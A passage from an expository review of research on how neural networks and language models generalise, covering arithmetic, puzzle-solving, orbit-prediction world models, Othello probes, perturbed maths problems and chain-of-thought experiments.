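*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) argues instead that three language models represent numbers on a helix, which combines circles with a straight line, and add them using a version of the clock method. Nikankin and colleagues accept that such wave-like patterns exist but think they are only part of the mechanism. The two views may be more similar than they seem, because a unit that responds to even numbers also follows a wave that repeats every two numbers. They still differ on whether the model combines these patterns by one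 procedure or just adds up their separate effects.

Both views concern numbers that the model reads as single symbols. Llama 3 reads all numbers up to 1,000 this way, so it can't apply the column method taught in schools to their digits. Nikankin and colleagues say that models that read one digit at a time might work differently.

### Numbers longer than those in training

Column addition works for numbers of any length because it repeats the same step in every column. *Length generalisation* (handling inputs longer than any in training) therefore depends partly on whether a network learns a reusable step. According to *Clustering and Alignment*, earlier research found that transformers split the addition of long numbers into parallel streams, one for each digit, and used different methods for different positions. A network that learned to add five columns this way would presumably have no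 method for a sixth.

The way a transformer keeps track of order can add to the problem. It reads all the symbols at once and uses a *position encoding* to identify where each one stands. In a simple design, every position has its own set of learned values. If no training example had more than 20 symbols, training never adjusted the values for position 21. Longer numbers also shift the digits. The tens digit of the second number is the fourth symbol in "12+34" but the sixth in "123+456". An encoding that marks each digit's column would avoid this shift, but its designer would then be supplying part of the column method.

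Writing out the steps can also help. Lotfi Jandaghi's doctoral thesis, *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (2025), describes "inductive scratchpads", in which the network writes down an intermediate state and works out the next state from that one alone. With these, networks handled arithmetic problems up to six times as long as those in training. Written steps don't ensure this, though, since Yang and colleagues' arithmetic network wrote out its steps too and its accuracy still collapsed on longer computations.

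The thesis also has a theory about which tasks need such steps. Suppose a network receives a shuffled list of statements such as "A leads to B" and "B leads to C", and has to say whether A leads to Z. Any two or three of the statements give almost no hint of the answer. The thesis measures this by a task's *globality degree*, the smallest number of symbols that must be considered together, in addition to how often each symbol occurs, to get useful information about the answer. It shows that ordinary transformers can't efficiently learn tasks with a high globality degree. Intermediate steps can solve the problem, since finding the next link in the chain takes only a few symbols.

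### Generalisation on the unseen

Another theory predicts which function a network will learn when part of the input never varies. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) considers inputs that are each +1 or −1. Suppose the correct label is x₁ · x₂, but x₁ is +1 in every training example. Then all of the functions

f = (1 − t) · x₂ + t · x₁ · x₂

fit the training data perfectly, whatever the number t. When x₁ is −1, they give (1 − 2t) · x₂, which is correct only for t = 1.

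Suppose the learner is biased toward formulas with as little weight as possible on products of many inputs. The only product of two inputs here has weight t, so the learner sets t = 0, which gives f = x₂. This formula is right whenever x₁ = +1 and wrong whenever x₁ = −1. More generally, if some inputs are constant in training, the simplest fit replaces them with their constant values.

The thesis reports, based on both theory and experiments, that transformers, linear networks and random feature models (in which training changes only the last layer) tend to learn such minimum-degree functions under gradient descent. For transformers, this is best read as a tendency seen in experiments, not a theorem about every transformer.

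*Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) applies the same reasoning to length. A short input can be treated as a long one whose last entries all equal a constant, such as +1. Suppose the label is the product of all the entries, and training inputs have at most three. The simplest formula that fits the training data cannot use any entry after the third, because replacing that entry with +1 would give a simpler formula that still fits. The learner therefore ends up with x₁ · x₂ · x₃. On inputs of length five, it ignores x₄ and x₅ and is right half the time, no better than guessing.

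A preference for simple functions is not enough to predict how a network will generalise, because the prediction depends on what counts as simple. "Multiply everything together" is a shorter computer program than "multiply the first three and ignore the rest", so a learner that preferred short programs could get the longer inputs right.

### A network that fails on a solved puzzle

In the 15-puzzle, the player puts fifteen numbered tiles in order by sliding them around a four-by-four frame with one empty square. Bhatia (2026) used the puzzle in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities* to show how much a network's skill can depend on its training examples. He published the demonstration on his own website, without peer review.

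A program solved a million randomly scrambled boards, and Bhatia wrote each solution as a sequence of symbols. The first 16 symbols described the starting board, the next ones identified the tile moved at each step, and a full stop marked the end. He then trained a GPT, the type of transformer behind ChatGPT, to predict the next symbol. This network was trained only on the solutions, whereas a language model asked about a puzzle such as the Tower of Hanoi may also have been trained on explanations of it.

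On 2,996 of 3,000 new random boards, the network played exactly the program's moves. It solved two of the remaining four with different moves and failed on the other two. Memorisation can't explain this, because the training set contained only about 0.00001% of the puzzle's more than ten trillion arrangements.

Bhatia then gave the network a board that was one move from solved. It made a few moves, then failed by trying to move a tile that was stuck. It also failed on an already solved board, where the right answer was just the full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

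This happened because Bhatia chose the training boards at random. Only about one random board in three million can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, so a million of them would probably include none. The network fails on inputs that are extremely rare in the training distribution, and an average score hides this. Bhatia calls it a failure to generalise out of distribution, though strictly speaking the random source could produce even a solved board about once in ten trillion draws.

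However, the training data did include nearly solved boards as intermediate positions in longer solutions. Only two boards are one move from solved, and every training solution passes through one of them just before the end. The network could handle these boards after a scrambled starting board and a long list of moves, but failed when one of them was the starting board. By contrast, a person who can finish a puzzle from some position can usually do so regardless of how the position arose.

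This is evidence that the network had not learned the rules of the puzzle in a form it could apply to any board. It had probably still learned something general, because it could hardly have solved thousands of new boards without tracking the tiles in some way.

### When a shorter rule uses the surroundings

Yang and colleagues have a theoretical explanation for such failures. It concerns the two kinds of arithmetic network whose accuracy diverged on long computations. One kind reads everything written so far, while the other, a *recursive model*, starts afresh on each subproblem and passes back only the answer.

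In the expression add(square(double(2)), 1), with all arithmetic modulo 10, doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 6, and adding 1 gives 7. To square 4, the recursive model receives only that subproblem, while the full-view learner also receives the original expression and the earlier steps.

Seeing more than the current subproblem does little harm on new problems from the training distribution. A full-view transformer can work out which subproblem is current and then do what the recursive model does. This rule is at most roughly a constant factor longer than the recursive model's, so the in-distribution bound for the shortest-rule learner grows by only about the same factor. In the experiments, the recursive model needed fewer examples to become accurate, but the full-view model caught up.

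The extra text can hurt performance outside the training distribution because it may allow a shorter rule. Suppose that in every training example, a number produced early in the computation happens to equal the final answer. A rule that copies that number is shorter than one that does the arithmetic.

Suppose the full-view learner's rule fits all the training data and is shorter than any fitting rule that reads only the current subproblem. Yang and colleagues prove that this rule must get at least one subproblem from the training data wrong when it stands alone, despite getting it right in its original surroundings. If the rule got all of these subproblems right on their own, it would be a fitting rule that needs only the current subproblem, so it couldn't be shorter than the shortest rule of that kind.

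The failure therefore occurs on a familiar subproblem in an unfamiliar setting, much like on the nearly solved boards. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens, and it concerns rule lengths, which are hard to measure in a trained network. It also suggests including the subproblems on their own in the training data, so that any rule that fits the data gets them right in that setting too.

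In the length experiment, training computations had at most 595 symbols. On computations between 1 and 1.25 times that limit, the full-view network scored 79.0% and the recursive one 99.3%. Between 1.5 and 2 times the limit, the full-view network scored 14.2% and the recursive one 99.6%. The recursive model's score dropped beyond five times the limit, which Yang and colleagues attribute to single subproblems that were longer than any in training.

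These results show that the full-view network failed, but they don't establish that it used a shortcut. To test for one, the researchers added misleading clues to the written computations. Each clue matched the answer throughout training but not in the test.

| Planted clue | Full view, ordinary test | Full view, clue broken | Answers that followed the clue | Recursive model, clue broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
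| A result from deep in the computation equals the answer | 100.0% | 7.0% | 92.7% | 87.3% |
| A number hidden in an intermediate step gives the answer | 99.7% | 0.3% | 99.3% | 86.0% |
| The answer's position, even or odd, gives it away | 100.0% | 9.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |

Three other clues, based on combinations of intermediate results, had similar effects. The full-view network followed them in 69.7% to 88.0% of its answers. In making these errors, the network was consistently applying a rule that had worked in training, rather than failing at random on hard problems.

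Every clue agreed with the answer in training, and ordinary text may rarely contain clues so reliable. The recursive model also benefited from a format that marked where every subproblem began and ended, and from the researchers' choice of problems in which nothing outside a subproblem affects its answer. Hiding everything outside the subproblem is an inductive bias that suits such problems, but it would remove information the network needs in a task where the surroundings matter, such as working out whom "she" refers to in a long story.

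## Predicting planetary orbits without the law of gravitation

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves around the sun in an ellipse. Astronomers could then predict a planet's position accurately, but the ellipse gave them no way to calculate the force on the planet. Isaac Newton's laws of motion and gravitation let them calculate that force, and Kepler's ellipses follow from those laws.

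A network trained to predict orbits might learn something like Kepler's description, something like Newton's, or neither. A *world model* is a network's internal representation of the states and laws that produce its data, and the network can also use it to answer questions outside its training task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked for such a model of gravity in a transformer. According to MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, success on a problem that scientists have already solved would justify more trust in similar networks on problems where nobody knows the answer.

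### Ten million solar systems

The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own symbol, or *token*. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next token, much as a language model predicts the next word.

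The transformer's predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect, on unseen solar systems from the same simulator. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet stays where it is.

### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues then tested how the network would generalise from a few examples of a new task. Their method is easiest to follow in a smaller experiment from the same paper. A counter starts at the left end of a row of five squares, and a network receives a list of its moves: left, right or stay. The *state* is the square where the counter is now. After pre-training a network to predict legal moves, the researchers test it in four steps:

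1. They toss a coin for each square to label it 0 or 1, and give 100 lists of moves the label of the square where each list ends.
2. They fine-tune a copy of the network on these 100 examples.
3. They use the copy to label new lists of moves.
4. They repeat this with new coin tosses until they have 100 copies, and compare the copies' answers.

"Right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end on the second square, so every copy should give them the same label. Two lists that end on different squares should get different labels in about half the copies, as the coin tosses would produce. A network does badly on the first comparison if it splits one state into several, and on the second if it lumps different states together. Both scores run from 0 for an uninformative network to 1 for a perfect one.

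This *inductive bias probe*, which the researchers base on the no-free-lunch theorems, checks whether a network's inductive bias follows the state.

On the row of five squares, every pre-trained network's top prediction was always a legal move. But the transformer scored only 0.48 for treating the same square the same way and 0.68 for telling squares apart. An LSTM, a recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

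For planets, the state consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. These vary continuously, so the researchers used weighted sums of them as labels and checked whether similar states got similar predictions. The network often made different predictions for orbits in very similar states, and it also made similar predictions for orbits in very different ones.

### Five wrong laws of gravitation

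Newton's law gives the force between a star and a planet as

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the orbit network on the correct forces in thousands of simulated systems. They then applied *symbolic regression*, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to its predictions for new ones.

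Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), and three of the five did not include distance. For comparison, the researchers gave the true state to a very simple learner, which predicted each force using the two most similar training examples. The same search recovered Newton's law from this learner's predictions in all five samples.

The network's predictions clearly did not follow Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues also conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. That conclusion is less certain, because the five samples were different sets of points from one test set, and poor predictions alone can make a formula search return a different answer each time.

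The comparison with the simple learner is also a little uneven. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so the network could not infer it from the positions, whereas the simple learner received it directly. The researchers partly allowed for this by including the forces at two moments of every test orbit in the fine-tuning data, so the network only had to account for the distance. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. Its force predictions also gave an incorrect law, F ∝ m₁ / eʳ.

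Three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also mostly predicted forces badly when given an orbit and ten correct force values. The prompt did not identify the values as forces, and newer models have since replaced all three.

### The board inside an Othello network

The orbit result seems to conflict with earlier research on Othello, a two-player board game. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A transcript lists only the squares played, so a network has to infer the colours from the moves.

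Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. The error rate was still only 0.02% when the training set left out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, so memorising games can't explain the result.

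The researchers then trained a probe, a small neural network, to predict the contents of each square from the transformer's internal activity. Its error rate was about 1.7%, compared with about 26% on an untrained transformer. To test whether the transformer used this information, they altered its activity until the probe's prediction for one square changed to a disc of the other colour. The transformer's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

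In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the board could be read from a weighted sum of the network's activity with up to 99.6% accuracy. Earlier weighted sums had done badly because they were fitted to detect black and white discs, whereas the network represents discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The researchers could change a disc's owner in this representation by adding a fixed pattern to the activity. The network's predictions then had 0.1 errors on average when checked against the legal moves on the altered board, compared with 2.7 without the change.

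This is good evidence that the network represents the board and uses it to choose moves. Yet Vafa and colleagues found that an Othello transformer did no better on their probe than one without any pre-training:

| Transformer | Same board, same label | Different boards, different labels | New task: which colour has more discs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without pre-training | 0.71 | 0.84 | 75.4% |
| Pre-trained on Othello | 0.70 | 0.62 | 95.6% |

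The last column gives accuracy on a separate task that depends only on the board. Pre-training improved accuracy on it a lot, so the network had learned something about the board that it could use for a new task.

Vafa and colleagues say that networks with better probe scores did better on the new tasks, but they report the correlations without a plus or minus sign. When calculated from the published scores for all ten networks (five designs, each with and without pre-training), the correlations between probe score and accuracy are almost exactly the reported size, from about 0.5 to 0.96, but all are negative. Networks with better probe scores therefore tended to do worse on the new tasks. Leaving out one untrained network with an extreme score does not change the sign.

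One possible reason is that the probe assigns unrelated labels to boards that differ by a single disc. A network that represents each square separately would tend to treat such boards alike and so score lower, although the same representation is ideal for counting discs. The labelling doesn't explain the score of 0.70 for identical boards, which shows that the fine-tuned copies also relied on something other than the board, such as the order of the moves.

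### What the next move requires

Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group together states that allow the same next moves, such as the three middle squares in the row of five, from which the counter can move either way. On Othello, the transformer's score for telling boards apart was 0.46 when the boards had the same legal moves and 0.63 when they did not. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the whole board, the networks often produced an incorrect board with the same legal moves as the true one.

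But a network that kept only the current legal moves would soon make mistakes. From the second square, the counter can move right three times, but from the third square only twice. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain how training can teach a transformer such distinctions before they matter. They divide the training signal into three parts:

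- The error on the next move directly favours information that helps predict that move.
- Later steps can read the activity from earlier ones, so errors on later moves also affect what the network represents now.
- The network uses the same parameters at every step, so a feature that it learns because it helps at one step also appears at others.

In their Othello network, the direct signal for squares that did not affect the next move was indistinguishable from zero, while the other two parts were positive. Probes could still read these squares better than chance, but less well than the squares that did affect the next move. This explains how a network can encode most of the board but encode the part that determines the next move more strongly.

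The network may not always use the board in the same way either. Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, it often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board became readable in. They suggest that it has simpler methods for a nearly full board. If so, it would resemble the language models that combine many partial rules for arithmetic.

### Tokens and the map of space

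Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the orbit network's design made Newton's law hard to learn. One problem was its 7,000 tokens, each of which stands for a bin. The network represents each token by a list of numbers that are random at first, so neighbouring bins start out unrelated and the network has to learn during training which bins lie next to each other.

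Liu and colleagues found that the trained network's token representations captured the coordinates only partly. A weighted sum could recover them with an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds of points. In small experiments on a simpler motion, halving the number of tokens reduced the unexplained part, 1 − R², by a factor of about 2.5. Doubling the training data reduced it by slightly less.

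They probably overstate the problem when they call a poor map a "deal breaker" because the force depends on distance. The network could hardly have predicted positions so accurately without precise spatial information in some form, and they accept that the map could exist in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. The tokens may have made distances harder to calculate, but not impossible to recover.

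Using the coordinates themselves as inputs and outputs avoids the problem. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that tokens worked better. Liu and colleagues found that this was likely because small errors feed into later predictions and grow until the simulated planet falls into the sun or flies away. They therefore added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With well-chosen noise, continuous coordinates gave more accurate predictions than tokens at every amount of training data they tried.

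### Two past positions or a hundred

Newton's law still did not appear after these changes. The remaining difference was the *context length*, the number of past positions that the network can use. Under Newton's laws, two are enough if the star's mass is known. Without gravity, the planet would repeat its last step, and gravity adds a small shift towards the star:

next position ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)².

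Suppose the star is at (0, 0), the time step is 0.2 and the units are chosen so that the acceleration is 1/r². A planet on a circular orbit moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). Repeating that movement would take it to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity shifts it by 0.2² × 1 = 0.04 towards the star, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

Liu and colleagues trained transformers with different context lengths on simulated orbits and looked for weighted sums of their activity that matched the force or the shape of the ellipse. The figures are approximate values of R²:

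| Quantity read from the activity | 2 past positions | 100 past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| Shape and orientation of the ellipse | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network represented the force almost perfectly when it was given two positions. When it was given 100, it represented the ellipse instead, as if it fitted a curve to the past orbit and continued it. Numbers of positions between these gave intermediate results.

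Longer contexts also gave more accurate predictions, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the ellipse being less sensitive to noise. Someone who chose between these networks by accuracy alone would therefore pick the one that represents the force less well. Descriptions based on the ellipse and on the force both fit the orbits, and the context length largely determined which one a network learned.

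The two descriptions would differ if something disturbed the planet. If a collision changed its speed, a rule that uses the last two positions would work again once both were recorded after the collision. An ellipse fitted to 100 positions would include positions from both the old and new orbits for much longer. Liu and colleagues expect the force-based network to generalise better to unfamiliar situations, but they call this speculation and did not test it. A network would need a causal model to cope with many interventions, but training on undisturbed orbits, which involve none, does little to make it learn one.

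A context of two would not have worked in the original experiment, because Vafa and colleagues used stars of between half and five times the sun's mass, whereas all the stars in the new study have the same mass. Two positions reveal a planet's speed but not how strongly the star pulls on it, so the network would need at least a third. The bins would also have hidden much of gravity's effect. Over a week, gravity shifts a planet orbiting a sun-like star at the Earth's distance from the sun by about the width of one bin, and it shifts planets further out by less. A short context is another inductive bias that suits a particular problem, like hiding everything but the current subproblem in arithmetic.

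### Reading a quantity and using it for a new task

The two orbit studies also measured different things. Liu and colleagues read the force from a network's activity, while Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network predicts forces correctly after a little more training. A network can contain a quantity without using it to learn a new task, so the first result does not guarantee success on the second test. Liu and colleagues did not fine-tune their networks on forces. They also did not alter the activity to see whether the predicted orbit changed, as the Othello researchers had done with their network's representation of the board.

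The study's data include only one star mass, so the force in them also depends only on the planet's position. A network could represent that force perfectly without any general rule about how mass affects gravity. The study therefore shows that design choices can produce an internal representation of force, but not that a network with this representation would pass the transfer test.

A network might also fail the transfer test because fine-tuning damaged what it had already learned, not because the knowledge was missing. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) makes this objection, claiming in its subtitle that "invasive adaptation corrupts latent physics". In the Othello experiments, the transformer's probe scores barely changed between 50 and 500 steps of fine-tuning. This is some evidence against gradual damage, but it doesn't rule out early damage or damage in the orbit network.

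Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, treats understanding as a matter of degree. He argues that networks often capture real regularities, but in separate pieces that work locally, without a few unifying principles. A network that represents ellipses but not forces fits this description fairly well, since the ellipse is a real regularity but covers fewer situations than the law of gravitation.

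Other researchers have changed the training method. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) describes a network trained on simulated positions and velocities without physical labels. Its internal frequencies matched Kepler's relation between an orbit's size and its period, with a fitted exponent of −1.4991 where the exact value is −1.5. This relation is another of Kepler's regularities rather than Newton's force. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes training a network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token.

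Researchers can also supply more of the physics directly. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built into its design recovered his law of gravitation from orbits. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) keeps next-token prediction but also trains the network to output the force, energy and angular momentum of each planet. If such a network predicts forces well, it has learned them from the extra labels, so its success doesn't show whether training on orbits alone would have been enough.

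## Language models on altered problems and harder puzzles

The orbit and Othello networks learned only by predicting the next item in a sequence. Language models begin that way, but their developers usually train them further by *reinforcement learning*, which rewards good answers. Developers may also let them use tools such as a program interpreter. Results for purely supervised networks therefore apply only partly to current language models.

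### From predicting text to earning rewards

Next-word training raises ln p(y), the log-probability that the model assigns to a text y from the training data. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answer y to a problem, and a program or another model gives that answer a reward r(y). A standard way to raise the average reward is to change the parameters in proportion to the average, over the model's answers, of

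r(y) × (gradient of ln p(y)).

Training a language model on rewards uses the same gradient as next-word training, but the model generates the text, and each text is weighted by its reward. Suppose a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Only the successful attempt changes the parameters, making that whole attempt more probable, including any wrong steps that did not prevent a right answer.

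A model can learn solutions that appear in no training text, because nobody has to write them out in advance. But someone still chooses the problems, and a shortcut that gets the right answers on them receives the same reward as the intended method.

These models also compute their answers differently from BERT, which passes each pair of sentences through a fixed number of layers. A *reasoning model*, a language model that has had a lot of this reinforcement learning, writes a long series of intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before it answers. In those steps it can try a method, find a mistake and start again.

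### What a model has already seen

Lake and Baroni could list every command in their SCAN training set, so they knew which test commands were new. Developers of large commercial models rarely disclose their training text, so a high score may reflect *contamination*, meaning that the text included test questions or close copies of them. A low score is also hard to interpret, because outside researchers can't tell how far the questions were from the training data.

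To reduce the chance that a model has already seen a test problem, researchers can generate new variants of known problems or use problems published after the model's training. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) compared results on two years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Models did worse on the 2025 problems than on the 2024 problems, although people did better on the 2025 ones. This suggests that some models had seen the 2024 problems, but the evidence is limited because each year's competition has few questions. The most thorough remedy is to train a model from scratch on data that the researcher controls, but this limits the model's size.

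### School problems with new names and numbers

GSM8K is a public collection of more than 8,000 school mathematics problems that need only the four basic operations. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. It also made some questions longer by adding clauses. In one question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $31. An added clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which makes the answer $24. A second clause then takes 25% off bills above $10, which makes it $18.

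A separate test used problems with an added clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but two of the models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

The researchers tested 25 models, giving each eight worked examples before every question. The table shows the accuracy of five of them.

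| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that language models can't reason logically and instead try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data. The column for irrelevant clauses supports this better than the column for extra clauses. Extra clauses make a problem harder, so anyone who sometimes makes mistakes will get fewer right, whatever their method. Subtracting the small kiwis, which were mentioned in an irrelevant clause, could be a reasonable guess about what the question's author wanted, because details in school problems usually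 matter. But o1-preview also took 10% off a shopping bill because prices had been 10% lower the year before, when the question gave current prices and asked for the current total.

The drops for new names and numbers were much smaller, and researchers have disputed whether they are real. A score of 85% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about seven points, more than Phi-3-mini's drop of 4.3. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the original models with a statistical method that accounts for differences in difficulty between questions. Only eight models showed a significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers on average, and adjusting for this removed the effect in four of the eight.

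A real drop can fail to be statistically significant, especially with so few original questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results aren't significant under one group of critics' assumptions, but they don't share those assumptions. Długosz and colleagues left out the OpenAI models and the irrelevant clauses, so their criticism doesn't apply to the largest drops in the table.

Those drops were measured in models from 2024, and stronger models have since done much better. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied seven kinds of change, at increasing strengths, to the same 100 problems. Distracting context caused a collapse in only one of the models it tested, GPT-4o-mini, which is also from 2024. New names and numbers can still lower scores, though. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) found some drop on altered GSM8K questions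 in every model it tested.

Small models still lose accuracy on altered problems, but training can help. Mirzadeh and colleagues had doubted that more data would help, because a small model they fine-tuned on 10,000 problems with one added clause got worse at problems with two. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026) trained small models to identify the logical relations in a problem. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters then scored 79.6% on GSM-Symbolic, compared with 70.7% after ordinary training on worked solutions and 52.9% before either kind of training. Running code seems to help less. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), a model that wrote programs lost slightly more accuracy on altered problems than one that wrote out its steps, though the difference was not significant.

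### Puzzles with more and more pieces

Several of the same researchers at Apple then changed the size of a problem instead of its wording. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The method is the same for any number of disks, but n disks take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. Shojaee and colleagues also used a puzzle with jumping checkers, one with stacks of blocks, and a river crossing in which actors and their agents share a small boat.

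"The Illusion of Thinking" tested three reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (with extended thinking), DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. It also tested versions of Claude and DeepSeek without long chains of thought. Claude and DeepSeek could write up to 64,000 tokens. Each model made 25 attempts at each size of puzzle, and a simulator checked every move.

On small puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of both fell to almost zero. As the reasoning models approached that size, they wrote shorter chains of thought, although they mostly had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt made almost no difference.

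*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by the language model Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiment for these failures. At about 10 tokens per move, a list of moves for 13 disks needs about 82,000 tokens, more than the limit. The models' output also sometimes stopped early, with a note that this was to keep the answer short. Some of the river crossings were impossible. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), N pairs can cross in a boat for k people only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. The boat held three, so the puzzle had no solution with six or more pairs.

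Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one. He ran too few trials to measure the success rate precisely. The program is a standard textbook exercise, so a model may have reproduced it from its training data.

Shojaee and colleagues responded by removing from their paper the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the river crossings with six or more pairs. The main result remained, because most models had already failed at three pairs, which need only 11 crossings. In the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, long before a model could reach its output limit. Lawsen himself notes that accuracy collapsed well below that limit, and suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. Stopping early could explain an unfinished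 list of moves, but not an illegal move at step 40.

Errors became more frequent as the puzzles grew, so the collapse was not just small random errors adding up over a longer solution. If every move is equally risky, a model that solves the five-disk puzzle 97% of the time has an error rate of about 0.1% per move and should still solve the eight-disk puzzle 78% of the time. The reasoning models were already collapsing at that size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made its first error before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10, although a constant error rate would put it at about the same move on average. DeepSeek-R1 failed slightly sooner when it was made to always choose its most probable next token, which removes randomness.

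Most plausibly, these models had learned the method for the Tower of Hanoi but couldn't carry it out reliably for hundreds of moves. The small networks that wrote out arithmetic failed on longer computations in a similar way. Familiarity with a puzzle may matter as well as its length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the 31-move Hanoi puzzle but failed the 11-move river crossing, and Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger river crossings are rarer on the web. They can't check this because they don't know what the models were trained on.

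The researchers did not allow tools, because a model could then run a standard program instead of working through the moves. Their results therefore concern what these 2025 models could do by writing alone, not what a person could do with them.

### Chains of thought in models trained from scratch

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided contamination by training their own models on strings of letters. The two main operations were "rotate", which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and "shift", which moves the first letter of the string to the end. A model asked to rotate and then shift APPLE should write the intermediate string NCCYR and then the answer CCYRN.

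The models got everything right on sequences of operations from the training data. On new sequences, the intermediate string and the answer came apart:

| Sequences in training | Sequence in the test | Intermediate string correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except shift, shift | Shift, shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| All except rotate, rotate | Rotate, rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
| Rotate, shift only | Shift, rotate | 0% | 100% |
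| Shift, rotate only | Rotate, shift | 0% | 100% |

The last two rows are possible because the order of these operations doesn't affect the result. A model that always rotates first gets the right answer to "shift, rotate" despite doing the steps in the wrong order, so a correct answer is poor evidence that a model followed the instructions.

The training data probably explains the result in the first row. Whenever a training sequence began with a shift, a rotation came next, so a model could ignore the second instruction then and still fit every example. The same gap in the data made "jump" hard in SCAN. Some of the other tests were impossible for any learner. For example, models trained only on "rotate, rotate" failed on "shift, shift", but their training data never showed what "shift" means.

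Changes in length and format also caused failures. Models trained on strings of four letters failed on strings of three or five, and examples show them adding or dropping letters to reach four. Inserting a meaningless symbol into the question lowered accuracy more than deleting or replacing one did.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chains of thought reproduce patterns from the training data, and that their success depends on how far the test differs from that data. They support this with a bound on the expected loss in a test:

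test loss ≤ training loss + 2B·Δ + B·√(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

Here B is the largest possible loss, n is the number of training examples, and the bound is meant to hold with probability 1 − δ. The distance Δ between the two sources is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one set of examples. It is 0 for identical sources and 1 for sources with nothing in common.

The bound does little to support their conclusion. The sets of four-letter and five-letter strings don't overlap, so Δ is 1 and the bound is at least 2B, but the loss can't exceed B. The same would be true for a model that had learned the operations for every length. Unlike the bound for the shortest-rule learner, this one also has no term for the complexity of what the model learned, so it can't hold for every trained model. A table of memorised examples would violate it.

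The experiments partly address the objection that small models may not represent large ones. Size made little difference among the models that the researchers trained from scratch, which had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters. The researchers also fine-tuned two existing models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, and saw similar declines.

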